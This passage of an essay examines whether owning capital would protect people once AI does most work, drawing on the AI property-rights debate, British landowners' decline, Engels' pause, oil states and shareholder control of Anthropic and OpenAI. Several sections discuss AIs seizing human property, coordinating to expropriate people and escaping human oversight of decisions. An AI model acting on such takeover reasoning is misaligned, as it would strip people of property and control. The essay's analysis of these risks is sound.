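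Zvi's objection is about the share. If AIs have property rights, they end up with all the capital even if everyone respects human titles. Salib and Goldstein would deal with this by taxing rich AIs just as governments tax rich people. In the leakage model, a tax makes a large difference. If a government takes a fraction *r* of the AIs' returns each year and people reinvest the money, the human share stops falling when it reaches

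*r* / (*r* + *l*).

A 10 per cent tax, if someone collected it, would leave people with half of all capital indefinitely when leakage is 10 per cent, and with about 17 per cent when leakage is 50 per cent.

It is also unclear why a company would spend billions of dollars building an AI that owned its wages. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan put this question to Assadi, who also wants AIs to have property rights and is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs. Assadi recalled that Filan had earlier asked Salib whether such rights were secretly a proposal to pause AI development. He suggested that developers could keep a partial stake in each AI's earnings. They could also train AIs to hand over their wages willingly, which would give developers a commercial reason to solve alignment.

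Filan objected that a developer who could train an AI to give up its wages could train it to do anything else, and would hardly need property rights to keep people safe. Assadi agreed that this would hold if such control lasted forever. But AIs' values may drift as people copy and modify them, and Assadi wants property rights in place before that happens.

### Whether anyone would enforce human titles

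A share is an entry in a database, and it is worth something because a state will enforce the owner's claim. Zvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks claiming ownership against a superintelligence is like writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Zvi also quotes Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, who describes two levels of "cope", or wishful thinking. Some people believe their labour will always be valuable. Others think this is naive, but trust that their shares in AI companies will always be valuable because private property will stay sacred and human-owned.

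Zvi adds that if people contribute neither useful work nor military strength, they will probably lose control of the state as well, and with it the courts and police that enforce their ownership.

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, replies that AIs would have their own reasons to leave human property alone. In Assadi's example, the other 49 American states could amend the constitution to let them seize everything in Alaska, worth about $1 trillion, and they would easily win a war. They don't, Assadi argues, because every other owner in the country would then worry about being next, and people would stop working and investing.

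The Bolsheviks tried something like this between 1918 and 1921, when they nationalised industry, requisitioned peasants' crops and banned private trade. As Assadi told Filan, industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest fell by 40 per cent, and Moscow and Petrograd together lost nearly 60 per cent of their population. A civil war was also going on, so the seizures can't explain all of these losses.

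Assadi applies the same reasoning to a future in which people own property but do no useful work. Suppose there are three kinds of AI, with A the least capable and C the most. If the AIs seized human property because people were no longer useful, the A systems could expect the same treatment once better models made them obsolete, so they would have reason to oppose the seizure. Even if the C systems were too strong for anyone to threaten, they might need the A systems' work and not want to frighten them into withholding it. The argument requires AIs to own property themselves, because an AI that owns nothing has no stake in keeping ownership secure.

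Filan doubts that AIs would see people as a precedent for themselves, since they might draw the line between those who do useful work and those who don't. Assadi answers that if progress continues, most AIs will one day be among those who don't. Filan also notes that AIs would gain more from conquest than people do. Americans who took over Alaska couldn't fill it with copies of themselves, but strong AIs could use computers seized from weaker AIs to run more copies of themselves. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy the computers first.

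The most uncomfortable comparison is with how people treat animals. People kill pigs without worrying that more powerful beings will later do the same to them. Assadi thinks most people have never considered the possibility, whereas AIs will know from the start that more capable AIs are coming. But Filan points out that people who do think about advanced AI mostly still eat meat.

Assadi's argument also assumes that there will be many AIs and that none could take over alone. A single superintelligence would not need a property system, and AIs that could coordinate perfectly might keep a property system for themselves and exclude everyone else. Assadi gives a 5 to 10 per cent chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve themselves so fast that one could pull far ahead. Otherwise, Assadi expects AIs to join the human economy gradually because their abilities are so uneven.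 Assadi's example is models that could solve mathematical olympiad problems but struggled to book a flight. That example is about a year old, and the period in which AIs need human institutions could be short.

Colonial history gives some reason to think the speed of the change matters. The British took control of India, but some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. In Tasmania, a technologically advanced society arrived suddenly among people who had no authorities it could negotiate with, and the colonists killed or removed those people. Assadi would expect AIs to behave more like the colonists in Tasmania if a powerful society of AIs met human society abruptly. If AIs developed gradually within mixed organisations, the better comparison would be Amazon, which is far more powerful than a man selling ice cream on the beach but doesn't seize his cart.

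If Assadi is right about the reasons AIs would have to respect property, human property would be safest when it made up only a small part of the economy. Suppose people own 90 per cent of all capital and AIs own 10 per cent. The AIs would become ten times as rich by seizing the human share. If people owned only 1 per cent, seizing it would make the AIs about 1 per cent richer but would still alarm every other owner. Zvi similarly suggests that AIs might act together to expropriate people if they were not losing their wealth fast enough. A tax that kept half of all capital in human hands would therefore give the AIs more reason to stop respecting human property.

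### A peaceful loss

Some people don't mind if the human share shrinks, as long as nobody gets hurt. Zvi would gladly accept freedom from ageing and a thousand times as much wealth in a world where others owned galaxies, provided political institutions were stable. Zvi also doubts that only human minds should have a claim to wealth. In reply, a reader imagined a man cheerfully saying the same thing when his galactic neighbours were about to kill him.

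The moral case for accepting such a future goes further than Zvi's. On this view, the kind of mind someone has matters, not whether it runs on cells or chips. Parents expect their children to inherit the world, even though the children will have their own goals. If AIs came to have rich preferences and perhaps experiences, people who valued a future shaped by their children would need some reason to object to one shaped by AIs. Those who hold this view still object to AIs that steal from people, impoverish them or make the planet uninhabitable.

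One reply to the comparison with children is that the same reasoning could justify welcoming anyone who took over. In the discussion of the blog essay, a commenter asked a defender of the peaceful handover, "can I have all your stuff?", since a wide enough circle of moral concern would make that loss acceptable too. The defender's case depends on AIs having lives that are valuable in themselves, not merely on their having taken control.

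Hoel and Aguirre think that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of the way they are built. They also think that even a conscious one would not have the right kind of consciousness to count as a person, partly because the leading systems increasingly work in swarms. If the same is true of later systems, wealth that passed to them would benefit only the people they traded with.

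## What happened to landowners, investors and workers during industrialisation

Before industrialisation, Britain's landowners lived much as people hope to live after full automation. They owned the most valuable capital in the country and lived on rent while other people did the work. Around 1700, farmland was worth four to five years of national income and made up more than half of British wealth. Over the next two centuries, factories, mines and railways became more important than fields. The landowners' history therefore gives some idea of how well owning an economy's capital protects people when the economy changes.

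### Landowners

Farmland became much less important to the economy before landowners lost any income. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, puts land rents at 21.8 per cent of national income in 1770 and 8.5 per cent in 1860. Yet Doepke and Zilibotti (2008), in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism*, cite figures showing that rents per acre tripled between 1790 and 1878. A growing population needed more food, so landowners became richer, but other incomes grew faster. The economic historian Eric Jones notes that estates of more than 10,000 acres still covered a quarter of England in the 1870s.

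Farmland near English towns had been hard to replace, but from the 1870s cheap American grain lowered the price of wheat, and rents fell. Jones, Burchardt and Tranter report in *The survival of three large agricultural estates* that average rents per acre dropped by 29 per cent between 1877 and 1901. On the Holkham estate in Norfolk, they dropped by 45 per cent between 1873 and 1894, and the owners struggled to find tenants even at the lower rents. Rents per acre in 1910 were still more than twice as high as in 1790, without adjusting for inflation.

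For most of this time, few owners of large estates could sell them, because most estates were under entail, which legally stopped each heir from dividing or selling the land. The Settled Land Acts of 1882 and 1890 let heirs sell, and many did once land prices had recovered. Rothery's *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935* gives the usual estimate that 6 million acres, nearly a fifth of England, changed hands between 1910 and 1921. Some historians dispute that figure, but others go higher. Nairn's *Landed England* cites an estimate by the historian F. M. L. Thompson that as much as a quarter of England changed hands in the few years after the First World War.

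A family could sell its land and keep its fortune. In 1873 the Strodes of Devon owned about 2,800 acres, which brought in £2,726 a year, a return of about 2.9 per cent on Rothery's estimate of the land's value. In the summer of 1919 they put land worth about £43,000 up for auction, and six months later George Strode asked a broker to invest £22,000 in eleven different securities. More than two thirds of the money went into Australian state bonds that paid 4.3 per cent on average. The bonds paid a better rate than the land had in 1873, and the family had little farmland left to look after, but government bonds gave it no share in the growth of industry.

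Some families were lucky to own something that industry needed. The Earl of Carnarvon's family received income from collieries in the Midlands. Its Shelford estate in Nottinghamshire brought in just over £10,000 in 1919 and £16,675 in 1924, by which time a colliery there was paying more than double its earlier rent. The Suttons of Lincolnshire owned several streets in Mayfair. When Sir Richard Sutton died in 1918, *The Times* estimated that the family's property produced £100,000 a year. The family's recorded rents in 1873 were less than £14,000, so most of the later income probably came from London.

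Most of the grandest families kept some land. All 26 ducal estates shrank between 1877 and 1966, but only four disappeared, according to research cited by Jones and colleagues.

### Why other families overtook them

Landowners started with far more money than the people who built the factories. In 1810, the average estate of a gentleman was more than three times as large as that of a merchant or industrialist, but by 1875 it was 16 per cent smaller. Of the 273 people who died as millionaires in Britain between 1900 and 1939, only 7 per cent came from the landed elite. The landowners' relative decline is surprising because people who already have money can usually take up new opportunities first, especially when others find it hard to borrow.

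Doepke and Zilibotti explain it by what parents taught their children. In their model, parents can influence how much a child enjoys leisure and how patient the child is, meaning how much weight the child will give to income late in life compared with income now. Parents care about the child's own happiness, so they encourage the tastes that will suit the life they expect the child to lead.

A simplified example shows how this drives families apart. Suppose a landowner's heir will have 50 to spend in the first half of adult life and 50 in the second. An artisan will have only 20 while learning the trade, but 100 as a master. If neither can borrow or save, and β is the weight each gives to later life, then

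value of the landowner's life = 50 + 50β

value of the artisan's life = 20 + 100β.

Raising patience (β) by 0.1 adds 5 to the value of a landowner's life but 10 to the value of an artisan's, so artisan parents have twice as much reason to teach their children patience. Patient children are also more likely to choose the trade, since it offers the better life only if β is above 0.6. Over several generations, the work makes artisan families more patient, which keeps them in the trade.

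Leisure works in a similar way. Parents have good reason to teach a child to enjoy music and fox-hunting if they expect the child to live on rents, but to put up with long hours if they expect the child to work.

These differences had little effect while the economy barely changed. Then industry offered large returns to people willing to work hard and live frugally for years before they saw much of the money. This suited the habits of the middle class but not those that landowners had developed over centuries.

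A good deal of evidence suggests that landowners didn't save. The urban middle class bought most of the government's bonds in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and the aristocracy held little stock in the East India Company. Landowners borrowed against their estates to fund their spending. An observer claimed in 1847 that owners had mortgaged between half and two thirds of English land. Landowners could have afforded to invest, since early factories were cheap. The historian Michael Postan thought that as few as two rich families of the fifteenth century could have financed the whole Industrial Revolution.

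Twenty-two per cent of industrialists had fathers who were farmers, so a lack of industrial experience doesn't explain landowners' absence from industry very well. Running estates doesn't fully explain it either, because landowners' younger sons had no estate to run. Most Cambridge students were landowners' sons, yet in a study of Cambridge graduates, none went into business or banking between 1752 and 1849, and only about 7 per cent did in the following half-century.

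Snobbery could explain the same facts. A gentleman who would have enjoyed running a mill might have stayed away because his friends would have stopped socialising with him. Doepke and Zilibotti admit that this is hard to distinguish from a real difference in tastes. Entail must also have played some part, since an heir who could not sell land had less money to invest elsewhere.

The industrialists' descendants also became less successful. A study of 1,149 British business leaders found that those who inherited firms added to their wealth more slowly than founders did, and that the third generation clearly did worse. The model predicts this, because a child who will inherit a factory has less need to work. If everyone lived on dividends, all parents would have the landowner's reasons to bring up children who enjoy leisure, though they might still teach them to save. The difference in patience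 between the classes in the model depends on poor access to credit. If the artisan in the example could borrow without interest and spend 60 in each half of life, a 0.1 increase in β would add 6, hardly more than the landowner's 5.

### Railway shareholders and their customers

Even a landowner with savings could not easily buy shares in a cotton mill. Before 1860, most business profits went to firms without shareholders, as Allen (2009) explains in *Engels' pause*, and early industrialists expanded mainly by reinvesting their earnings. Railways cost too much for a few partners to build, so they became the first large part of the industrial economy that outsiders could buy shares in.

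Many people bought railway shares at the wrong time. Prices roughly doubled between 1843 and the summer of 1845, and Parliament approved thousands of miles of new line. By 1850, shares had lost about two thirds of their peak value. Some companies had built competing routes between the same towns, and others had built lines that few people needed.

More cautious investors still earned less than manufacturers. John Michael Williams, a landowner whose family had made its money in mining, held £90,000 of shares in a Cornish railway in the 1840s. Rothery reports a return of 4 per cent, or £3,600 a year. In the 1850s, wool and worsted firms earned between 12 and 16 per cent on their capital. At those rates, £90,000 would have earned at least £10,800 a year. Part of a manufacturer's profit was a reward for running the business well, so Williams could not have earned all of that as a passive investor.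 But the comparison suggests that the investments open to outsiders were not the most profitable.

Railway customers did better than many shareholders. Where two lines competed for the same freight, merchants could keep most of the money they saved by switching from canals. Data centres would gain in the same way if other chips caught up with Nvidia's. Passengers also benefited from an 1844 act that required new railways to run at least one train a day with covered third-class carriages and fares of no more than a penny a mile.

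The wider benefits arrived after the boom had ended. On Crafts's figures, steam power, which drove railways and ships as well as factories, added about 0.2 per cent a year to output per worker between 1830 and 1850. It added 0.41 per cent a year over the next two decades, enough to raise output per worker by more than 8 per cent in 20 years. Someone who bought railway shares in 1845 probably lost money despite being right about the technology. The same could happen to data-centre shareholders if several companies each build enough data centres to serve the same customers.

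### Workers and Engels' pause

Most people in industrial Britain owned neither land nor shares. Allen calls the decades when their wages grew more slowly than output per worker "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in 1845. From 1780 to 1840, wages adjusted for the cost of living grew by 12 per cent, while output per worker grew by 46 per cent. From 1840 to 1900, these real wages grew by 123 per cent and output per worker by 90 per cent.

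Over the whole 120 years, output per worker grew to about 2.8 times its starting level and wages to 2.5 times, so workers eventually received nearly a proportional share of the growth. But by Allen's figures, someone who started work in 1800 would have seen no increase in the average real wage for 30 years.

To find out who received the income instead, Allen multiplied average earnings by the number of workers, and rent per acre by the area of farmland. He counted the rest of national income as profit. By this method, labour's share fell and capital's share roughly doubled. Since profit is the remainder, any error in the wage figures produces an opposite error in profits.

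Crafts thinks there was such a mistake, caused by using the wrong prices. A mill worker, for example, might make cloth that sells for £50 a year and earn £30, or 60 per cent. A new machine doubles the amount of cloth, but the price halves, so the year's output still sells for £50. The worker still earns £30. If the worker spends it all on food and rent, which cost the same as before, the real wage has not risen although output has doubled. The mill owner has gained nothing either. The people who buy cloth have gained, and many of Britain's customers were abroad.

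Measuring labour's share means comparing wages with the prices of what workers made, while comparing wages with the prices of what workers bought shows how well they lived. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose by 43.9 per cent. Wages rose almost as much, by 39.8 per cent, when adjusted for the prices of what workers made, but by 27.1 per cent when adjusted for the prices of what they bought.

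| Year | Land's share | Labour's share, Allen | Labour's share, Crafts | Capital's share, Allen | Capital's share, Crafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 22% | 57% | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| 1800 | 18% | 56% | 56% | 26% | 26% |
| 1840 | 13% | 49% | 59% | 39% | 28% |
| 1860 | 9% | 44% | 60% | 47% | 31% |

Crafts estimates that capital's share of income rose by almost exactly as much as land's share fell, while labour's share hardly changed. Crafts has better evidence than Allen. The calculation uses price data from 2015 that Allen did not have, and an independent estimate puts labour's share at 57.8 per cent in 1856. Allen's later work, which used tables of social classes drawn up at the time, also found a stable share for labour, at 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846.

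The economic historian Gregory Clark is more optimistic still and estimates that workers' real earnings rose by 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840. Neither Allen nor Crafts finds Clark's wage data convincing.

Even if employers did not take a larger share from workers, living standards improved very slowly. On the figures Crafts uses, wages bought only 11.6 per cent more in 1820 than in 1770. There was little growth to share because most of the economy did not yet use the famous inventions. The population was also growing three times as fast as before. Crafts calculates that in earlier centuries such an increase would have cut wages by about 25 per cent, so even a small rise was a good result.

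Some workers lost much more than the averages suggest. Handloom weavers at first benefited from machines, because mechanical spinning gave them plenty of cheap yarn. Their number grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, and their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Then power looms displaced them. By 1830 their pay was back to 75 pence, and by 1850 only 43,000 were left. A weaver who was 20 in 1805 had lost nearly three quarters of their weekly pay by 45. Meanwhile, new kinds of work appeared for other people, and the number of lower-middle-class families grew from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846.

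Allen argues that wages lagged at first because new technology needed more capital than Britain had, which raised profits. Property owners did most of the saving, and their higher profits paid for more machines. By the middle of the nineteenth century there was enough capital to equip the workforce, and wages then rose along with output per worker. Other historians give more weight to food prices. The Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, kept bread expensive until 1846, and after 1870 the American grain that hurt landowners let workers buy more with their wages.

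Allen's explanation works only if machines need people to run them. Otherwise, extra machines do not make workers more valuable. In Restrepo's model of an economy where computers can do every essential task, output keeps growing while each worker's pay stays the same, which would be an Engels' pause that more investment could not end.

### How far the comparison with landowners holds

The blog essay on human disempowerment takes the aristocracy's decline as a warning to anyone who expects to live on capital after AI takes over the work. Landowners began with most of the capital and controlled the government, yet in Britain they lost their dominance without a revolution. Because they knew roughly what a field could produce, they could set a farmer's rent high enough to leave him little more than a bare living. But they did not know what a factory on the same site would earn, so the industrialist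 kept what it made above the rent.

Many landed families stayed rich even after losing their dominance. Rothery traced what 250 landowners from 124 gentry families left when they died between 1870 and 1935. The average was around £78,000, excluding most of the land tied up in family settlements. It was highest for those who died in the 1910s, when many families were selling land, and Rothery suggests the sales may partly explain this.

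The rise in the 1910s depends heavily on a few people. Six of the ten richest landowners in the study died in that decade, and they left two thirds of the decade's total. The other 39 landowners who died then left an average of about £53,000, close to the average of about £51,000 for the whole period excluding the ten richest. Ordinary gentry fortunes therefore seem to have held steady.

The study may also miss some families that failed, because Rothery chose families that still had substantial land in 1873 and appeared in *Burke's Landed Gentry*, a directory of established families. Rothery also could not find records for 41 of the 291 heads of these families. Individual records can also understate a family's wealth. John Michael Williams left £1.6 million in 1880, and his son Michael left only £43,470 nine years later, probably because most of the money was in a trust.

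Even if the fortunes did hold steady, their owners became poorer relative to everyone else, because British output per worker rose by about half between 1860 and 1900. Doepke and Zilibotti predict this kind of relative decline, which need not involve an absolute one. Both sides of the argument about the aristocracy can therefore be right, because the essay is about landowners' share of wealth and power, while its critics are mostly thinking of how well landowners' heirs live.

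In other countries, governments often forced landowners to give up their property. The Bolsheviks seized Russian estates without compensation. After the Second World War, the Japanese government made landlords sell at fixed prices, and inflation soon made the payments almost worthless. Choosing better investments inside those countries would not have saved many of these families. Even in Britain, some owners probably sold because they feared higher taxes after the "People's Budget" of 1909. Government action therefore explains part of the aristocracy's decline, and that part doesn't support the essay's claim that owners gradually lose their property even when everyone respects their right to it.

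Investors today can also move their money more easily than an eighteenth-century landowner could. They can sell a property fund and buy shares in a chip company within minutes, with no entail to prevent the sale. The rich already own large amounts of most kinds of financial asset, whereas the old aristocracy owned little besides land. But the most profitable new firms of the Industrial Revolution had no shares to sell, and ordinary savers could buy into SpaceX and Anthropic only after most of the early gains had gone to others.

 

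The landed families were rich enough to lose most of their lead and remain comfortable, but people with small stakes have no such margin. Many handloom weavers owned their looms, and so had a stake in the textile industry of their day, but the looms lost their value along with the weavers' skill. For households like these, it matters a great deal whether their stake includes the new capital or only the old, and whether it is large enough to live on.

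### Horses

The economist Wassily Leontief suggested in the early 1980s that machines might do to workers what tractors had done to horses. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull a plough, but feeding them cost more than their work was worth.

People's wages could also fall below what it costs to live. But unlike horses, which got none of the income from the tractors that replaced them, people can own shares in the machines that replace them and vote for governments that tax the owners. People without savings can't buy shares, so they can only vote.

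## Whether ownership gives people influence once their work does not

Governments have always had reasons besides elections to look after their citizens, because they have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Employers have needed people to work. If AI removes these needs, people will have only their votes, unless owning capital gives them another way to influence governments and companies.

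### How work gives people weight

A government that depends on taxes has a reason to make its taxpayers productive. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied only 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country (a group of mostly rich states). Most of the rest came from people's pay and spending, so a school that raises a child's later earnings also raises later tax receipts. Governments also need most people to pay without resisting, and people pay more willingly when they think they get something back.

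People also have influence because states need them to serve as soldiers and police, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Even a dictator needs people to work for the secret police. A state that wants a motivated army drawn from the whole population has a reason to offer that population schooling and political rights. It also can't treat its soldiers' families too badly, and the soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd.

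Suppose a port takes in $1 million a day and pays its 1,000 dockers $300,000. If they all strike, the owners lose $700,000 a day even after saving the wages, so they have a good reason to settle. Now suppose automatic cranes replace 950 of the dockers and the other 50 maintain the cranes. Those 50 can still close the port, although their wages are a tiny part of its costs, but the 950 who were replaced can no longer affect it.

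People could keep their wages and still lose the bargaining power their work gives them. In Restrepo's model, once computers can do every essential task, a general strike would cost the economy no more than the strikers' pay, which might be 1 per cent of output.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use workers' leverage to explain why democracy spread. As Trammell and Patel summarise the argument, industrialisation gave economic power to a large mass of workers who could easily organise. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, say it helped that more workers lived in towns and more of them could read. A ruling class that feared a revolution could promise higher pay or cheaper bread, but it could break the promise once the threat had passed. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the vote was a more credible concession because it gave people a way to defend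 their other gains later.

Industrial workers can't be the whole explanation for democracy. India gave every adult the vote in 1950, when most Indians worked on farms and could not read. But if workers' leverage helped create democracy in the industrial countries, people there have some reason to worry about losing it.

### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who developed this worry in 2025, call it the intelligence curse. They argue that AI would remove the financial reason to invest in people and weaken people's ability to help or hinder rulers who want to stay in power.

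Drago and Laine argue that teaching may not be a safe job even if many parents would prefer a human teacher to a better AI one, because someone has to pay for the school. At present the state recovers some of the cost when pupils grow up and pay tax. If the pupils will never earn anything, the state loses that return, and the school competes for funds with data centres that would make the country richer and stronger. A country that taxed its AI companies to support its people might also fall behind one that didn't.

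Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone wants to push people aside. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, go on strike or boycott a company. They also influence institutions without trying, because an economy or a state that relies on human workers has to keep those workers reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every modern society has had it.

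Each step towards losing influence could be sensible. A tax office uses AI to assess returns because the AI makes fewer mistakes. A ministry uses AI to draft laws, and members of parliament, who can't follow the drafts, use AI to check them. Elections continue, but a voter who dislikes a tax assessment or a law may struggle to find an official who made the decision or a politician who understands it.

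Kulveit and colleagues see a danger even in the most obvious remedy, which is to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the government for money instead of supplying it. The government could threaten to cut off their income, and they would no longer have the leverage of withholding taxes.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this kind of scenario, points out that the scenario assumes AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption may not hold, because chip factories need working courts, reliable power and political stability. A society that was falling apart might stop improving its AI before people became unnecessary. In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, though, society stays stable, the economy booms and people are well off, but machines make most of the decisions.

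*AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to build a good life, from disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes. A large enough dividend would protect its owner from much of the incapacitation. Whether owning shares would also help prevent disenfranchisement depends on what rights come with them.

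### What happened in oil states

Some governments already live on income that few of their people help to produce. The economist Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran in 1970, called such countries rentier states. Foreigners paid the government directly for oil, so it could spend money without taxing anyone, buy off pressure groups and suppress dissidents. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, later writers summed this up as "no representation without taxation", reversing the slogan of the American Revolution.

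Political scientists still disagree about whether oil has this effect. An oil state may be undemocratic for reasons much older than its oil, so comparing it with other countries can mislead. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) therefore compared countries with their own past, using data going back as far as 1800. It found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on natural resources. Many of its tests suggested that resources helped democracy.

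Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and allowed oil's effect on democracy to change around 1980. Before 1918 no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person a year, so more than half of the record can't show whether oil had an effect. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so more than twice as often as those with it. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers, the others were five times as likely to become democratic.

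They think the difference lies in who received the money. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. The timing fits the rentier argument, because oil can free a government from relying on taxpayers only if the government gets the income. If AI has a similar effect, it would probably be strongest where the state collects the profits. Where a few companies collect them, the government would depend on those companies.

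Smith and Waldner accept that oil matters but doubt that there is a general curse. Since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers have become democratic while those in the Middle East have remained autocratic, and Indonesia and Mexico both emerged from dictatorship despite their oil. Smith and Waldner attribute most of the apparent curse to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and they argue that survivorship bias distorts even that evidence. A larger neighbour might have absorbed a tiny monarchy without oil, leaving nothing to compare with Qatar. After correcting for this bias, they found no curse.

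Other reviews fall in between. Ahmadov (2013) combined the results of earlier studies in *Oil, Democracy, and Context* and found that oil is associated with less democracy, though the link varies a lot by region and by a country's type of institutions. Brooks and Kurtz (2022) consider the question unresolved in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, partly because researchers measure oil income badly. Schmoll and Swenson agree in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that there is no consensus on a curse, but they see substantial evidence that oil wealth helps authoritarian governments stay in power.

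Much of this evidence is about whether dictatorships open up. For citizens of rich democracies, it matters more whether oil money can close a democracy down, and existing institutions seem to matter a great deal to that. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries between 1935 and 2014 and found signs of a curse when they did not account for earlier democratic institutions. Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that Guyana's recent discovery of an enormous amount of oil has not transformed its politics as the curse predicts.

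Norway is the most encouraging example. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, contrasts the economic success of Norway and Botswana with the failure of Nigeria and Venezuela. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service and little corruption, long before it discovered oil, and it now saves much of the oil money in a public fund. But oil provides only about 30 per cent of the state's revenue, so the government still relies heavily on people who work. Although Norway shows that a good democracy can handle a large income from oil, there is no example of a democracy surviving when it needs almost nobody's labour.

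Oil money has sometimes given people a better life without giving them power. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 by 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. One explanation is that Oman's rulers spent more on their people because they faced a serious threat of revolt. Drago and Laine expect that threat to fade once governments have AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones.

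### What a shareholder can do

If people's work stops giving them influence, owning shares might. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can remove them, and the directors choose the chief executive. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* explains that directors normally also have a legal duty to act in the shareholders' interests. Shareholders can sue directors who breach this duty, and those who are still unhappy can sell their shares.

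Voting works badly when many people each own a little. Suppose America's 130 million households owned Anthropic in equal parts. If the company were worth $1.3 trillion, each household's stake would be worth $10,000. Now suppose replacing a bad director would raise the company's value by 1 per cent, but the campaign to do it would cost $1 million. Success would earn the households $13 billion in total, but a household that paid for the campaign would receive only $100 of that. An investor paying for the campaign alone would need a stake of at least $100 million to break even.

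Funds can act for millions of savers, which reduces this problem. But the fund owns the shares, and its manager usually casts the votes. A saver might want AI companies to keep more people in work, while the manager votes for whatever raises the share price. Some large managers now let savers choose between a few voting policies. The manager of an index fund also can't sell its shares in a company they object to while that company stays in the index.

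Lawsuits are useful when directors steal from the company or use their position to benefit themselves, but courts seldom overrule an honest business decision, however unpopular. They would be especially unlikely to help a shareholder who wanted a company to give up profit for its workers' sake, since directors usually have a duty to pursue profit.

Selling is the easiest right to use, but it has little effect on what the company can do. On the second day of trading, Anthropic's shares fell back almost to the $83 at which the company had sold them, before closing at $88.91. Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that these were trades between investors, so they did not change how much the company had raised. A low share price can hurt a company that needs to raise more money or pays its staff in shares. But selling shares does not disrupt a company's operations the way dockers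 do when they withdraw their labour, because the data centres keep running and the buyer receives the dividends instead.

AI could give shareholders somewhat more influence. A household's AI assistant could read every company report, find other owners who agreed and vote on every resolution, all for very little time or money. That would remove much of the problem with small holdings, but the household would have to trust the assistant, and perhaps the company that made it.

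Shareholders also get some influence just from having money to spend. Companies make things for people who can pay, and a household with a good dividend remains a customer. But a cash payment from the state would give them the same influence.

### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

Even well-organised shareholders would have trouble getting their way at the leading AI companies. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that nobody will be able to outvote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the other six founders, because of the founders' special share.

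The trust that chooses most of Anthropic's board is only a limited check on the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The trust would run Anthropic only after enough founders had left.

Such arrangements are common in technology. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Evan Spiegel at Snap also have shares with extra votes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. These shares can be good for the public, because investors often want quick profits and founders with secure control can refuse to rush out a dangerous product. But the public then has to rely on the founders' judgement, much as the subjects of an oil monarchy rely on the king's.

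OpenAI separates ownership from control in a different way. Its non-profit foundation appoints the board, even though Microsoft owns about as much of the company. If the government gave every American household some OpenAI stock on the same terms as Microsoft's, the households would get a claim on the profits but no say in who runs the company.

Suppliers may have more influence over an AI company than most of its shareholders do. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. Google supplies some of its computing and holds mostly non-voting shares. Google also agreed to provide financing. It bought about $10 billion of stock in November, after which Anthropic could still ask it for another $10 billion. Zinner reports that Broadcom, which bought about $1 billion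 of stock, supplies equipment and offers loans to help pay for it. These companies can bargain because they would be hard for Anthropic to replace, as the 50 technicians were for the port.

OpenAI's staff showed how much leverage workers can have when they are hard to replace. In November 2023, the board, which had full legal control, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The employees won because nobody else could do their work, so the same threat would achieve nothing if AI systems could do it.

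Even founders with a majority of votes could lose control in practice to AI systems that know more than they do. A board deciding whether to let an AI run all the company's purchasing might rely on one AI system to prepare the figures and another to check them. The directors could refuse, but they would have no independent way to tell whether refusing was wise, and a competitor that let an AI do its purchasing might overtake them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI work to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely. Owners could pay for a rival AI to inspect the first one, which would help as long as the two didn't make the same mistakes or pursue the same goals.

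### Support for people whose work earns little

People without leverage may fare better than the pessimists expect. Trammell and Ho point out that almost every developed country already pays large sums to people whose labour earns little, including the old, the disabled and the destitute. These payments don't have to stop when the group gets bigger.

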